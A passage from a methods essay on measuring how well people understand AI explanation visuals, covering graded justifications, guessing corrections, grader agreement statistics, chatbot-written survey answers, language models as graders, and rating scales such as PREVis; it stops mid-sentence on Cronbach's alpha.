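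Across all of Buzzo and Montecinos's tests, no more than 1 per cent of responses combined a right answer with a missing or completely wrong justification. They suggest that having to justify an answer discouraged students from guessing. If so, asking for reasons changes how people behave, and a group that has to give them may study a chart more carefully than a group that only ticks options. The effect may be weaker outside a course, since these students could earn two of the three points for each question from the justification.

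### What explanation studies do with reasons

Studies of AI explanations have tied written responses less closely to individual answers. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a game-playing AI's explanations in a study of 69 people. They scored participants' predictions of the AI's moves and separately used a rubric to grade written comments about how it worked. The rubric score measures a person's overall understanding of the AI, so it can't show whether a particular prediction was a guess.

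In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) collected a reason for every prediction. They analysed only the predictions, but the reasons they quote show why asking for them is useful. One participant wrote "I have little reason to support this" and named two other moves that seemed just as possible. If that prediction had been correct, right-or-wrong scoring would have counted it as understanding.

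Researchers can also use participants' justifications to decide whom to exclude from a study. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, taught people about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They added an irrelevant input called "Work Life Balance", which the explanations always ranked as least important, and excluded anyone who later used it to justify a prediction. After this and several other checks, 107 of the 200 participants remained.

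Mindlin and colleagues treated the planted input as a test of attention, but a person can pay attention and still misread an explanation. Filtering out that person removes a case where the explanation failed from the results. Grading their reasons as insufficient instead would have kept them in the data.

Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, asked people seven open questions about a credit-approval system, such as what it had decided for a customer called John. A human evaluator marked each answer 1 or 0. Open questions nearly eliminate blind guessing because there are no options to pick from. But the answers don't show where people found them, which mattered in this study because people with the basic version of the system were allowed to search the web, and many did.

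None of these four studies pairs each answer with a grade for its own reason, as the two-tier tests do.

### Forty people and one question

Suppose 40 people answer the loan question. Existing debt gets 26 votes, and the other three options get 14 between them. A researcher can estimate how many of the 26 were lucky without reading a single reason, by assuming that everyone either knows the answer or picks blindly. Blind guessers are wrong three times out of four, so 14 wrong answers imply about 18.7 guessers, of whom about 4.7 guessed right. That leaves 21.3 who knew. In general:

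people who knew = right answers − wrong answers ÷ (number of options − 1)

Here the formula gives 26 − 14 ÷ 3, or about 21.3. Examiners also use it to score individuals. As *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009) explains, each wrong answer then loses the test-taker a fraction of a point, which is a third with four options. Someone who guesses blindly gains nothing on average.

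Now suppose graders apply the rubric. They find 17 justified correct answers and 9 that are right but unjustified. Luck accounts for about 4.7 of the 9, which leaves roughly four people to explain. They could be:

- people who read the chart correctly but wrote too little, such as "I looked at the graph"
- people who relied on a belief about debt
- people who saw that two bars pointed left and guessed between them
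- extra lucky guessers, since 7 lucky answers from 19 guessers would be nothing unusual.

The written reasons can often separate these groups. The formula can't, because it estimates a number and doesn't identify anyone.

The formula also depends heavily on the assumption that people who don't know the answer guess blindly. If they all recognised the two negative bars and guessed between those, half would be right. The 14 wrong answers would then imply 14 lucky guesses, and only 12 people would have known the answer. If instead all 14 chose income because they thought the longest bar is always the answer, nobody guessed, and all 26 may have known. So the same result could mean that anywhere from 12 to 26 people knew the answer, or fewer than 12 if some relied on their beliefs about debt.

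The spread of wrong answers can help show how people reached them. Blind guessing would put about four or five of the 14 on each wrong option. If nearly all are on income, people probably misread the chart, and if nearly all are on the missed payment, they probably guessed between two bars. *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates* makes a related distinction between guessing from partial knowledge and guessing from cues in the question, and warns that cues can work better than partial knowledge on easy questions.

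Even researchers who don't correct for guessing should report the score that chance alone would produce. *SketchXplain* (2026) asked people which of six facial expressions a visual conveyed, and its results chart marks chance with a dotted line at 16.7 per cent. For the loan question, the line would be at 25 per cent, well below the 65 per cent of people who answered correctly.

### Why an average hides the result

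Because the grades are numbers, it is tempting to average them. But if everyone gives a right answer with no justification, the average is 1, and if half the group gives fully justified answers and the other half gets the question wrong, the average is also 1. The same thing can happen with less tidy results. Here are the 40 people from the example next to another 40 who saw a different chart:

| | Chart A | Chart B |
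|---|---|---|
| Right, sufficient reason | 17 | 3 |
| Right, missing or insufficient reason | 9 | 37 |
| Wrong | 14 | 0 |
| Average grade | 1.075 | 1.075 |

Chart A works for some people and fails for others, so its designer should find out what went wrong for the 14 it failed. Everyone who saw chart B got the answer right, but hardly anyone could explain how, which may mean that the question was too easy to answer from common sense. The average hides this difference because it treats going from a wrong answer to an unjustified right one as equal to going from an unjustified right answer to a justified one, which nothing in the rubric supports.

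Researchers should therefore report how many responses fall into each category, and split the wrong answers by whether the reasoning was sound. If they need one main figure, the best choice is the share of justified correct answers (42.5 per cent for chart A and 7.5 per cent for chart B), reported beside the share of all correct answers. For chart A, the first share is a cautious estimate of how many people got the answer by reading the chart, and the second is a generous one.

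### Alternatives to grading reasons

Grading takes time, and there are cheaper ways to deal with guessing. Most of them handle luck better than they handle prior belief:

| Method | A lucky guesser | Someone who thinks "debt always hurts loans" |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" option | May choose it | Has no reason to choose it |
| Confidence rating | Probably reports low confidence | Reports high confidence |
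| More questions of the same kind | Falls towards chance | Stays right wherever debt is the answer |
| Charts that contradict common beliefs | Falls towards chance | Gets them wrong |
| Model with a guessing parameter | Gets less credit on average | Looks knowledgeable |
| Credit by distance | Gets full credit | Gets full credit |

An "I don't know" option has to be distinct from "cannot tell from this explanation", which is a claim about the chart and, for this question, a wrong one. People differ in how willing they are to admit ignorance. Examiners can encourage them to admit it by giving more points for no answer than for a wrong one, and *Test item response time and the response likelihood* notes that test takers seem to prefer a reward for leaving a question blank to a penalty for getting it wrong. A penalty of a third of a point won't deter someone who has narrowed the options to two,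 since a guess still gains a third of a point on average.

Science tests added confidence ratings as a third tier, after the answer and the reason. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues explain that when both the answer and the reason are wrong, high confidence suggests a misconception and low confidence suggests a lack of knowledge. Some tests now have four tiers, with separate confidence ratings for the answer and the reason, because a student may be sure of one and not the other. These ratings help a designer tell whether a chart misleads or confuses people, two problems that need different fixes. They are less useful for checking right answers, because people who over-read a chart can be more confident than those who don't, as in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues.

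Luck matters much less when a test has more questions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* gave each person 20 test cases with two possible answers, and only about one blind guesser in fifty would get 15 or more right. On a shorter test of five questions with four options each, about one guesser in ten would get at least three right, so if three counts as a pass, some people who know nothing will pass. Foley (2016), in *Getting Lucky*, warns that guessing every answer at random can be an effective way to pass some professional-style exams.

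Asking more questions doesn't expose a mistaken belief that keeps producing the right answer, so researchers need cases in which the belief fails. In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of diagrams that show how probabilities depend on one another. They made two versions of a diagram about an invented skin condition that might come from visiting a beach or using a sunscreen, and the versions had different right answers. In one, sunscreen use affected the probability of the condition mainly through its link with beach visits, and in the other mainly through a direct link. Someone who relied on common sense would give the same answer to both and be wrong on at least one.

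The study also included control questions that people could answer without the explanations. The groups with explanations did no better on these than the group without, but they did clearly better on three of the four types of question that required the explanations. So their advantage is unlikely to come from being better at tests in general.

For the loan chart, a researcher could add an applicant whose score fell most because of a long time in the same job. People who read the bars would give that answer, while people who rely on their beliefs about lending would probably still say debt. This directly tests whether a person's method works on another chart, which graders try to infer from a written reason when they use the rubric. Using both helps because a wrong answer on the unusual chart doesn't show why the person got it wrong.

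Item response models take a statistical route. They use everyone's answers to estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which applies them to AI models instead of people, sets out three common versions. The fullest gives the probability of a right answer as:

c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker people, and c is the guessing parameter. If c is 0.25, someone of very low ability still has about a 25 per cent chance of answering correctly, and someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5 per cent chance. The simplest version, the Rasch model, leaves out a and c.

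Mindlin and colleagues used a one-parameter model of this kind to account for some predictions being harder than others. The model has no term for guessing, although participants had only two possible answers. But the researchers also tested participants before showing any explanations, which gives a baseline.

These models need a lot of data. *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options* (2024), which uses such models to work out which wrong answers deserve partial credit, suggests about 500 students for a test of five questions with five options each. The models also assume that, among people of equal ability, the answer to one question doesn't depend on the answer to another, a condition that *Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018) calls local independence. An answer and the reason for it depend on each other, so researchers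 would have to score each pair as one item.

### Credit for near misses

When a question has many possible answers, lucky guesses are rare, but almost everyone is wrong. Koujalgi and colleagues had 86 people predict an AI's next move on a board of 36 squares, in a game like noughts and crosses where four in a row wins. On the four predictions, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people were right. Scores like these make it hard to tell whether one explanation works better than another.

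Their solution uses the value the AI gives every square, which here is its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Loss in Value is the value of the move the AI chose minus the value of the move the person predicted. Loss in Rank does the same with the AI's ranking of the moves. On the first prediction, the AI valued its best square at 0.2118 and its second best at 0.2009, so someone who predicted the second best lost only 0.0109. On the second prediction, the same mistake lost 0.0427 because the gap between the top two squares was larger, but the loss in rank was 1 both times.

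Grading the justification is fairer than right-or-wrong scoring when the AI rates two moves as equally good and picks one arbitrarily. A person who predicts the other move has understood the AI just as well and loses no points.

In practice, the new measures were a modest improvement. Right-or-wrong scoring had shown no significant differences between the groups, while the new measures showed one. On the first prediction, people who saw a particular pair of explanations together did worse than the others. This could easily be chance, since the p-value was 0.042 and there were several predictions and measures to test. Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study that had only four possible answers, and found no differences.

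Hamid and colleagues had more success. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between their two versions on one of 17 predictions, while Loss in Value showed "visibly noticeable" differences on six. That phrase describes how the plots look, which is weaker evidence than a statistical test of each difference. But people's comments helped explain the pattern. One version listed the AI's top five moves from the previous turn. This list helped people when the game continued along the same lines but misled them when the latest move had changed the situation.

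Scoring answers by their distance from the correct one works best for questions with numerical answers. If the model gives a new applicant 54, a prediction of 56 shows a better grasp of the model than a prediction of 90. Distance works less well for the question about which input lowered the score most. Debt took off 12 points and the missed payment took off 6, so an answer of missed payment would be off by 6 points, time in job by 16, and income by 30. Someone who chose income may have compared the lengths of the bars carefully and overlooked only their direction, yet they would lose far more points than someone who guessed the missed payment at random.

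## How far can the grades be relied on?

A count of 17 justified correct answers from 40 people about the loan chart depends on what the graders accepted as a sufficient reason. Two other graders might have accepted 12, or 22. Researchers can narrow that range by grading carefully, and they can measure the remaining disagreement. They will find it harder to tell whether someone who gave a good reason understood the chart, or even wrote the reason themselves.

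### From pilot to published grades

Researchers should try out the rubric on a few responses before the study, and be ready to replace it. *Read, Critique, or Sketch?* (2026) describes a test of chart literacy in which people criticise three flawed charts aloud. The first rubric listed points that a good critique should mention, each worth a set number of marks. One point was the 3D effect on a treemap, a chart made of nested blocks. Some people criticised the effect because it made the chart hard to read, while others defended it because it left room for labels. The quality of their argument was a much better sign of their skill than the side they took. After a pilot with five people, the researchers replaced the list with broad criteria, such as how well someone judges what works in a chart, and graded each on a five-point scale from "none" to "excellent".

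The loan question doesn't need such broad criteria, because only one sound line of reasoning leads from the chart to the answer. Unless good answers to a question can contradict each other, a narrow rubric is worth keeping, because two graders can apply one more consistently.

If a study compares two charts, the graders shouldn't know which chart a response is about. A grader who designed chart B may read "I looked at the long one" more generously when it comes from chart B's group. The researchers can remove the labels and shuffle the responses together. Some responses will still reveal the chart, for example by mentioning "the red dots". To estimate how often this happens, the researchers can ask the graders to guess the chart for each response and compare their accuracy with chance.

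Two people should then grade the responses without seeing each other's grades, and calculate their agreement before discussing them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of online surveys, reports an agreement coefficient of 0.65 between two coders, and 100 per cent agreement after they discussed their differences. Only the first figure shows how clear the coding rules were. If a dispute exposes a gap in the rubric, the graders should fix the rubric and regrade every response the change affects, including those they had agreed on.

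Researchers should publish the rubric with real examples of each grade, especially the close calls, so that readers can judge whether they would have graded them the same way. It is even better to publish all the responses. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) did this with data from interviews with 39 people. Privacy sometimes prevents this. The critique study released material from its online participants but withheld recordings of students and researchers, whose colleagues might have recognised their voices.

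### Cohen's kappa

Two graders will agree on some responses by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders mark 100 reasons as pass or fail:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 63 | 7 |
| Grader A fails | 8 | 22 |

The two graders agree on 85 of the 100 responses. Grader A passes 70 and grader B passes 71. If they had assigned those passes at random, both would have passed a given response about 49.7 per cent of the time (0.70 × 0.71) and both would have failed it about 8.7 per cent of the time (0.30 × 0.29). Chance agreement is therefore about 0.58, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64, which means the graders achieved about 64 per cent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

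On a common scale, which *BLUEX v2* (2026) uses for grades on Brazilian university entrance questions, kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and higher ones as "almost perfect". Agreement here is "substantial", with 15 people in 100 passing with one grader and failing with the other. These disagreements matter a great deal for conclusions about individuals, but less for the overall pass rate, which is 70 per cent with one grader and 71 with the other.

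Kappa also depends on how common each grade is. If grader A passed 90 responses and grader B passed 91, and they still agreed on 85, chance agreement would be 0.828 and kappa only 0.13. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), human experts and a language model sorted 50 pieces of reasoning into categories. Kappa was near zero or negative for two categories that raters used at most four times, even though the raters' totals were close. This is a good reason to publish the full table of grades next to kappa.

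The three-grade rubric for the loan question has another problem. A wrong answer automatically gets a 0, so the graders can't disagree about it. Of the 40 people in the earlier example, 26 chose the right answer. Suppose each grader accepts 17 of those 26 reasons, but they disagree about six of them:

| What the researchers include | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The 26 reasons behind right answers | 0.49 |
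| All 40 grades | 0.77 |
| All 40 grades, with quadratic weights | 0.90 |

Quadratic weights, which are common for ordered grades, count a disagreement between 0 and 2 as four times as bad as one between 1 and 2. All six disagreements here are between 1 and 2, so the same six can look like mediocre or near-perfect agreement. The researchers should report the 0.49, because only the reasons required judgement.

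The grades can be wrong even when kappa is 1. Suppose someone writes that debt lowered the score the most "because paying it off would add 12 points". Two graders with the same misconception about the bars would both accept this. People who wrote the rubric together are especially likely to share a mistake, so it helps to have a sample graded by someone who knows the model well and had no part in the rubric.

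### Two studies and their graders

In the critique study, participants also sketched the best chart they could for each of five datasets. Two researchers graded 69 critiques and 15 sketches from a final pilot, with weighted kappas of 0.81 for the critiques and 0.76 for the sketches. One of them then graded the main study alone and took difficult cases to the rest of the team. The kappas therefore don't directly measure the reliability of the main study's grades, and the kappa for sketches is based on the work of only three people.

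The main study compared 42 online workers, 21 students who had taken a visualisation course, and 17 visualisation researchers. It also included two multiple-choice tests: Mini-VLAT, which asks factual questions about charts, and CALVI, which asks about misleading ones. The groups differed more on the graded tests:

| Test | Groups with significantly different scores |
|---|---|
| Sketching | All three |
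| Critique | Researchers and online workers; researchers and students |
| CALVI | Researchers and online workers |
| Mini-VLAT | None |

Mini-VLAT was too easy, with most people scoring above 80 per cent. The grades have a different problem. The grader recognised many of the visualisation researchers' voices, and knowing that an expert was speaking may have made their answers sound more expert. This could have widened the gaps between researchers and everyone else. It is less likely to explain the gap between students and online workers on the sketching test. The paper suggests masking voices or grading from transcripts in future.

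Scores for sketching, critique and CALVI correlated with each other at 0.52 to 0.59, while Mini-VLAT scores correlated with them at 0.30 to 0.39. So a multiple-choice score is a poor substitute for a graded response, though measurement error and Mini-VLAT's low ceiling would also have reduced the correlations.

Grading raises different problems in the game study of 69 people, which compared two versions of an AI's explanations. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) sorted people's comments about the AI into 35 ideas, such as "agent picks high score". Pairs of researchers independently coded 20 to 26 per cent of each group of ideas and agreed 80 to 82 per cent of the time. One member of each pair coded the rest. The paper reports percentage agreement but no kappa.

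The AI's creator then picked ten of the ideas to score and set a weight, or a range of weights, for each. Participants earned 15 points for saying that the AI ignored its opponent's moves and lost 15 for saying that it could learn. The creator knows which statements are true, but how many points each deserves is a matter of judgment. The researchers therefore tried four sets of weights, and the ranking of participants barely changed. This was a sensible check, although all four sets gave the same weights to correct statements about how the AI behaves.

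A bigger concern is that the score counts every mention of an idea. With the final weights, someone who made each of the six correct points once would score 52. The average was 129 for the redesigned explanations and 109 for the originals, so people must have earned much of their score by repeating points. Some repetition is reasonable, since people could spot new flaws as the games went on, but counting every mention also rewards writing more.

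The difference between the versions was barely significant (p = 0.049 in a one-sided test for improvement), so a few different coding decisions could have changed the result. People with the redesigned version were no better at predicting the AI's moves, and may have been worse. They may have learned general facts about the AI that didn't help with particular moves, or they may just have had more to say.

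### Does the reason show what the person understood?

Some people understand a chart but lack the words to explain it. One participant in the critique study correctly described the confidence intervals on a line chart as "auras" around the lines. A grader looking for the technical term would have marked this answer down. Graders can avoid that mistake by accepting any wording, but that doesn't help someone who writes only "the bar". An interviewer can ask "Which bars did you compare?", and an online form can ask everyone the same follow-up question, though some people will still write too little.

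Fluent writers, by contrast, may get credit for understanding they don't have. If the loan chart's legend says that bars to the left of zero lower the score, someone can copy that sentence without knowing how to use it. Similarly, many online workers in the critique study relied on rules from school and asked for a legend on a chart that already had a label on every line. A rubric can guard against this by requiring a detail from the case itself. A writer could take "Bars on the left lower the score" from the legend, but would have to look at this applicant's chart to write "debt's bar goes further left than the missed payment's."

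People may also invent a reason after answering. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe what caused their choices, so they give a plausible explanation instead. In one experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. The critique study's researchers also noticed that many low scorers formed an instant opinion of a chart and then worked backwards to justify it.

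This objection is serious if a researcher wants to know what caused an answer, but less so if the researcher wants to know whether the person can read the chart. Someone who picked debt on a hunch, then found the longest bar on the left when the researcher asked why, has shown that they can find it. They haven't shown whether they would have looked without being asked, but a chart that contradicts common beliefs about lending can help test that.

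Asking for reasons may make people think harder, as Buzzo and Montecinos suspected of their physics students. If everyone in a study has to give reasons, comparing two charts is still fair, but both groups may do better than a busy loan officer who glances at the screen. To check for this effect, researchers could ask a random half of the participants for reasons and compare the two halves' answers. Asking for reasons only after each answer is final isn't enough, because after the first question people expect to be asked.

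### Reasons written by a chatbot

An online participant can send a chatbot a screenshot of the loan chart and paste in its reply. Estimates of how many people do this vary widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics. About a third of them reported using language models for open-ended survey questions in summer 2024.

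In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin recorded what people did while taking surveys. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of 50 people taking a five-minute survey on Prolific and 84 per cent of 49 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform. Nobody knows how many used a chatbot, but the gap between the platforms is too large for the method to explain.

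The flagged answers had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and covered more themes, so they would score higher on a rubric that rewards detail. But only 67 per cent of the flagged people passed a simple multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91 per cent of the rest. Nearly all the flagged people came from Mechanical Turk, which may explain part of the gap. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the other questions carelessly. In a study of the loan chart, people who did this would give wrong answers with excellent reasons. A chart whose labels are hard to match to its bars would produce the same pattern, so researchers should check the paste records before concluding that the chart is at fault.

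Attempts to stop participants using AI had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it, but they flagged only four of the 50 people they hadn't asked. Blocking copy and paste worked badly on Mechanical Turk, where at least 27 per cent of participants still seem to have used a chatbot and 29 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Spoken answers may be harder to fake. The critique study excluded two people on suspicion of using AI, partly because they said they were drawing one kind of chart while drawing another.

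AI agents can also complete a whole study with no person involved, and two 2026 studies produced different results on how common this is. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and detected agents at rates of 11 to 16 per cent on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 per cent elsewhere. Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) used different tests, and 6 to 41 per cent of participants failed them, depending on the platform. Only 2.4 per cent of people tested in person failed, but careless people online might fail more often, so the online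 failures can't all be assumed to be agents.

Written reasons can help researchers detect AI agents completing surveys. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each and compared the results with those of 3,242 people. The agents' free-text answers differed from people's much more than their ratings or timing did.

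Researchers who notice responses written by language models don't always act on them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text online, of whom 44 had noticed such responses. Of those 44, 57 per cent excluded them, while 14 per cent kept them without any special treatment. It is best to choose a rule before grading begins and to report how many people it removes from each group. If a confusing chart leads more people to use a chatbot, excluding those people will make the chart look clearer than it is.

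### Language models as graders

A language model can grade thousands of reasons in the time two people need for a few dozen. How closely its grades match human ones depends on the material. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) covers 1,200 answers to technical exam questions. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark psychology coursework and exam answers from three UK universities. The table compares their kappas with those from two studies mentioned earlier. The first and last rows use weighted kappas, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

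| Study | Model and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* | 0.89 (best model) | 0.95 |
| *BLUEX v2* | 0.64–0.69 | 0.82 |
| *Learning How to Cube* | 0.45–0.48 | 0.37 |
| Corsi and colleagues | 0.28–0.61 | Not measured |

A reason for choosing "existing debt" is more like a short exam answer than a psychology essay, so the higher figures are probably the better guide. Newer models may do even better. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (November 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash closely matched human graders on four maths exams. When the researchers checked the exam papers with the largest disagreements, they found that the model was sometimes right and the human graders had made clerical errors.

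A specific rubric seems to help. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT graded 60 short medical answers too generously until the researchers gave it a rubric for each question. A structured rubric also improved agreement on the Linux exams. However, Corsi and colleagues found that a full rubric helped none of the three models and made one clearly worse. Their rubrics were each university's general marking criteria, which may explain the difference.

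Grades from several models still need to be checked against people's, because the models can share mistakes. Corsi and colleagues' three models erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with an expected 19 per cent if their errors were independent. The models agreed with each other most at the university where they agreed least with human markers.

A rubric that people find easy to apply may still be hard for a model. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, analysed 890 results from models grading schoolchildren's short answers and found that agreement between humans didn't predict agreement between models and humans. Models did worse on questions where the grader had to interpret meaning. Many of these models are now old, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that a high kappa between human graders means a model will agree with them.

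*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95 per cent accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to what the researchers are studying. Suppose 100 people see chart A, another 100 see chart B, and 50 in each group give a sufficient reason. A model grades 190 of the 200 reasons correctly but wrongly passes ten about chart A. Chart A then has a pass rate of 60 per cent and chart B has 50 per cent, although the true rates are equal.

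A model's grades could easily favour one chart if that chart leads people to write longer or more polished reasons. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of the assignments, mostly linguistic ones such as vocabulary and readability. The models' combined marks were reliably correlated with 20 of these features, compared with five for human marks. The same tendency could raise the marks of reasons that a chatbot wrote.

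Before relying on a model's grades, researchers should therefore:

- have two people grade a random sample of the study's own responses, with enough from each chart, without seeing the model's grades
- use part of that sample to write the prompt and keep the rest to test it
- compare the model's agreement with each person to the agreement between the two people
- check whether the model is more generous to one chart, or to longer reasons
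- choose the model, prompt and settings before comparing the charts, and publish them.

The last check matters because small choices can change a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models, now more than a year old, led to a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time. By trying different models and a few rewordings of the prompt, they could produce a false positive for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where there was no real effect.

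Baumann and colleagues also found that using just 100 human labels often protected against false positives better than adding a large number of model labels. Many studies of explanation visuals have only about 100 participants, and two people can grade 100 one-sentence reasons in an afternoon.

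## What do ratings of understandability and usefulness measure?

Ratings need no graders, and each participant can give one in a few seconds by ticking a box. Researchers can easily report the average, but interpreting it is harder, because someone can think well of a chart in one respect and badly of it in another.

### Three opinions about one chart

Suppose a loan officer looks at the loan chart and rates three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

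| Statement | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This chart is easy to read | 5 | It has four labelled bars |
| I understand how the model works | 2 | The chart covers only one applicant |
| This chart would help me do my job | 3 | It gives reasons for the score but doesn't show what the applicant could change |

These ratings are consistent. The engineer who built the model might give 5, 5 and 1, because finding faults in a model requires charts of many applicants. A participant recruited online has no loans to decide, so they have to guess about someone else's job when they rate the third statement.

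Researchers use "understandability" for several of these opinions and for others. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), it means feeling that one understood the phrasing, and the item was included mainly to filter out people with poor English. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compares two ways of explaining why software flagged a product review as fake. Its understandability scale covers two opinions about the explanations (which was easier to understand and which was clearer) and one about the AI (which explanation made its decision process more transparent).

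*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, by Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, measures only whether people understand the inputs that an explanation names. If the loan chart used the label "revolving utilisation" instead of "existing debt", people could compare the bars just as easily, but many wouldn't know what the label meant.

### One item or several

A single Likert item is quick, but the answer depends heavily on its wording, and researchers can't tell a careless answer from a considered one. A multi-item scale combines the answers to several statements so that careless answers partly cancel out, but this works only if the statements are all about the same thing. The loan officer's three ratings are about different things, so their average of 3.3 doesn't describe any of the officer's opinions.

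Researchers use factor analysis to check whether survey items belong together, by identifying groups of items that people tend to answer alike. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied it to a survey that combined items on explainability and found three groups, which the paper interprets as transparency, usability and simulatability. This is some evidence that people can tell such qualities apart when they rate an explanation.

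### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, proposed a scale of eight items for rating an explanation after using it. They define satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system. Participants rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that the explanation:

- helps them understand how the system works
- is satisfying
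- has enough detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the system
- is useful to their goals
- shows how accurate the system is
- lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to.

The wording has a slot for the system's name, so researchers can adapt it easily. *Explaining AI Without Code*, for example, used all eight items and filled the slot with "the trained model".

For some visuals, two of these items have right answers. The loan chart doesn't show how accurate the model is or when its score is unreliable, so anyone who agrees that it does has misread it. An officer who knows this and strongly disagrees with both items will score eight points lower, out of 40, than one who strongly agrees with both. Part of a high satisfaction score for this chart could therefore come from misunderstanding it.

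The evidence for the scale is weak. Hoffman and colleagues drew up nine items from earlier research and asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They converted the votes into an agreement score from −1 to 1. Average scores for different groups of experts ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, and the recommended minimum was 0.50. The usual version of this method counts only "essential" votes, but they also counted "useful" votes, which makes agreement easier to reach. Most of the experts built or studied AI systems, and they may want different things from an explanation than a loan officer does.

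The researchers then asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30. This is a large difference, but with so few people it wasn't statistically significant at the usual level. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were deliberately sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors. The volunteers must have used a different version of the scale from the one researchers now use, because eight items rated from 1 to 5 can't add up to 42.75. I don't think these results can support Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that the scale was valid. They also report no factor analysis, so it isn't clear whether the eight items measure one opinion or several.

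Other scales have similar problems. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) notes that the System Causability Scale, a ten-item alternative, was validated only in one small pilot study in medicine.

### PREVis, a scale for charts

Cabouat, He and colleagues (2024) developed the *PREVis* scale to measure how readable people find a visualisation, because earlier studies had used so many different questions and answer formats that nobody could compare the results.

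They collected words from 34 studies' questionnaires, from participants' comments and from 29 visualisation experts, and turned them into 39 candidate statements. After interviews with 11 people about the wording, 29 statements remained. The researchers then showed 1,758 people one of six visualisations each, had them answer questions about it, and asked them to rate it on every statement. Factor analysis suggested four groups of items, from which they kept the best 11:

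| Subscale | Example | A fault in the loan chart that might lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (3 items) | "It is obvious for me how to read this visualization" | Nobody explains the baseline of 50 |
| Layout (3 items) | "I don't find this visualization messy" | Labels overlap the bars |
| Reading values (3 items) | "I can easily retrieve information from this visualization" | The bars have no numbers |
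| Reading patterns (2 items) | Data features, such as a minimum or a trend, are visible | The longest bar doesn't stand out |

A new sample of 148 people then rated three network diagrams, and the items formed the same four groups. The ratings were almost unrelated to how extraverted people were, as the researchers had hoped. Layout ratings correlated at 0.74 with computer measurements of the diagrams' layouts. But the three diagrams differed a lot in readability, so this doesn't show that PREVis can distinguish two fairly similar versions of the loan chart.

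Cabouat and colleagues advise against averaging the four subscales. Of their six visualisations, an unfamiliar kind of family tree received the lowest rating for understanding but a better layout rating than a pie chart and a crowded line chart. An overall average would have hidden that its readers needed an explanation more than a tidier picture.

PREVis is much better tested than the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, but it measures only the first of the loan officer's three opinions. None of its 11 items mentions a model, so someone who wrongly believes that clearing the debt would add 12 points could strongly agree with all of them. Cabouat and colleagues also leave open whether the ratings predict how well people read a chart.

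### What Cronbach's alpha can't show

Researchers often defend a scale by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to its items rise and fall together. If the answers to each item are about equally spread out, alpha depends on just two things:

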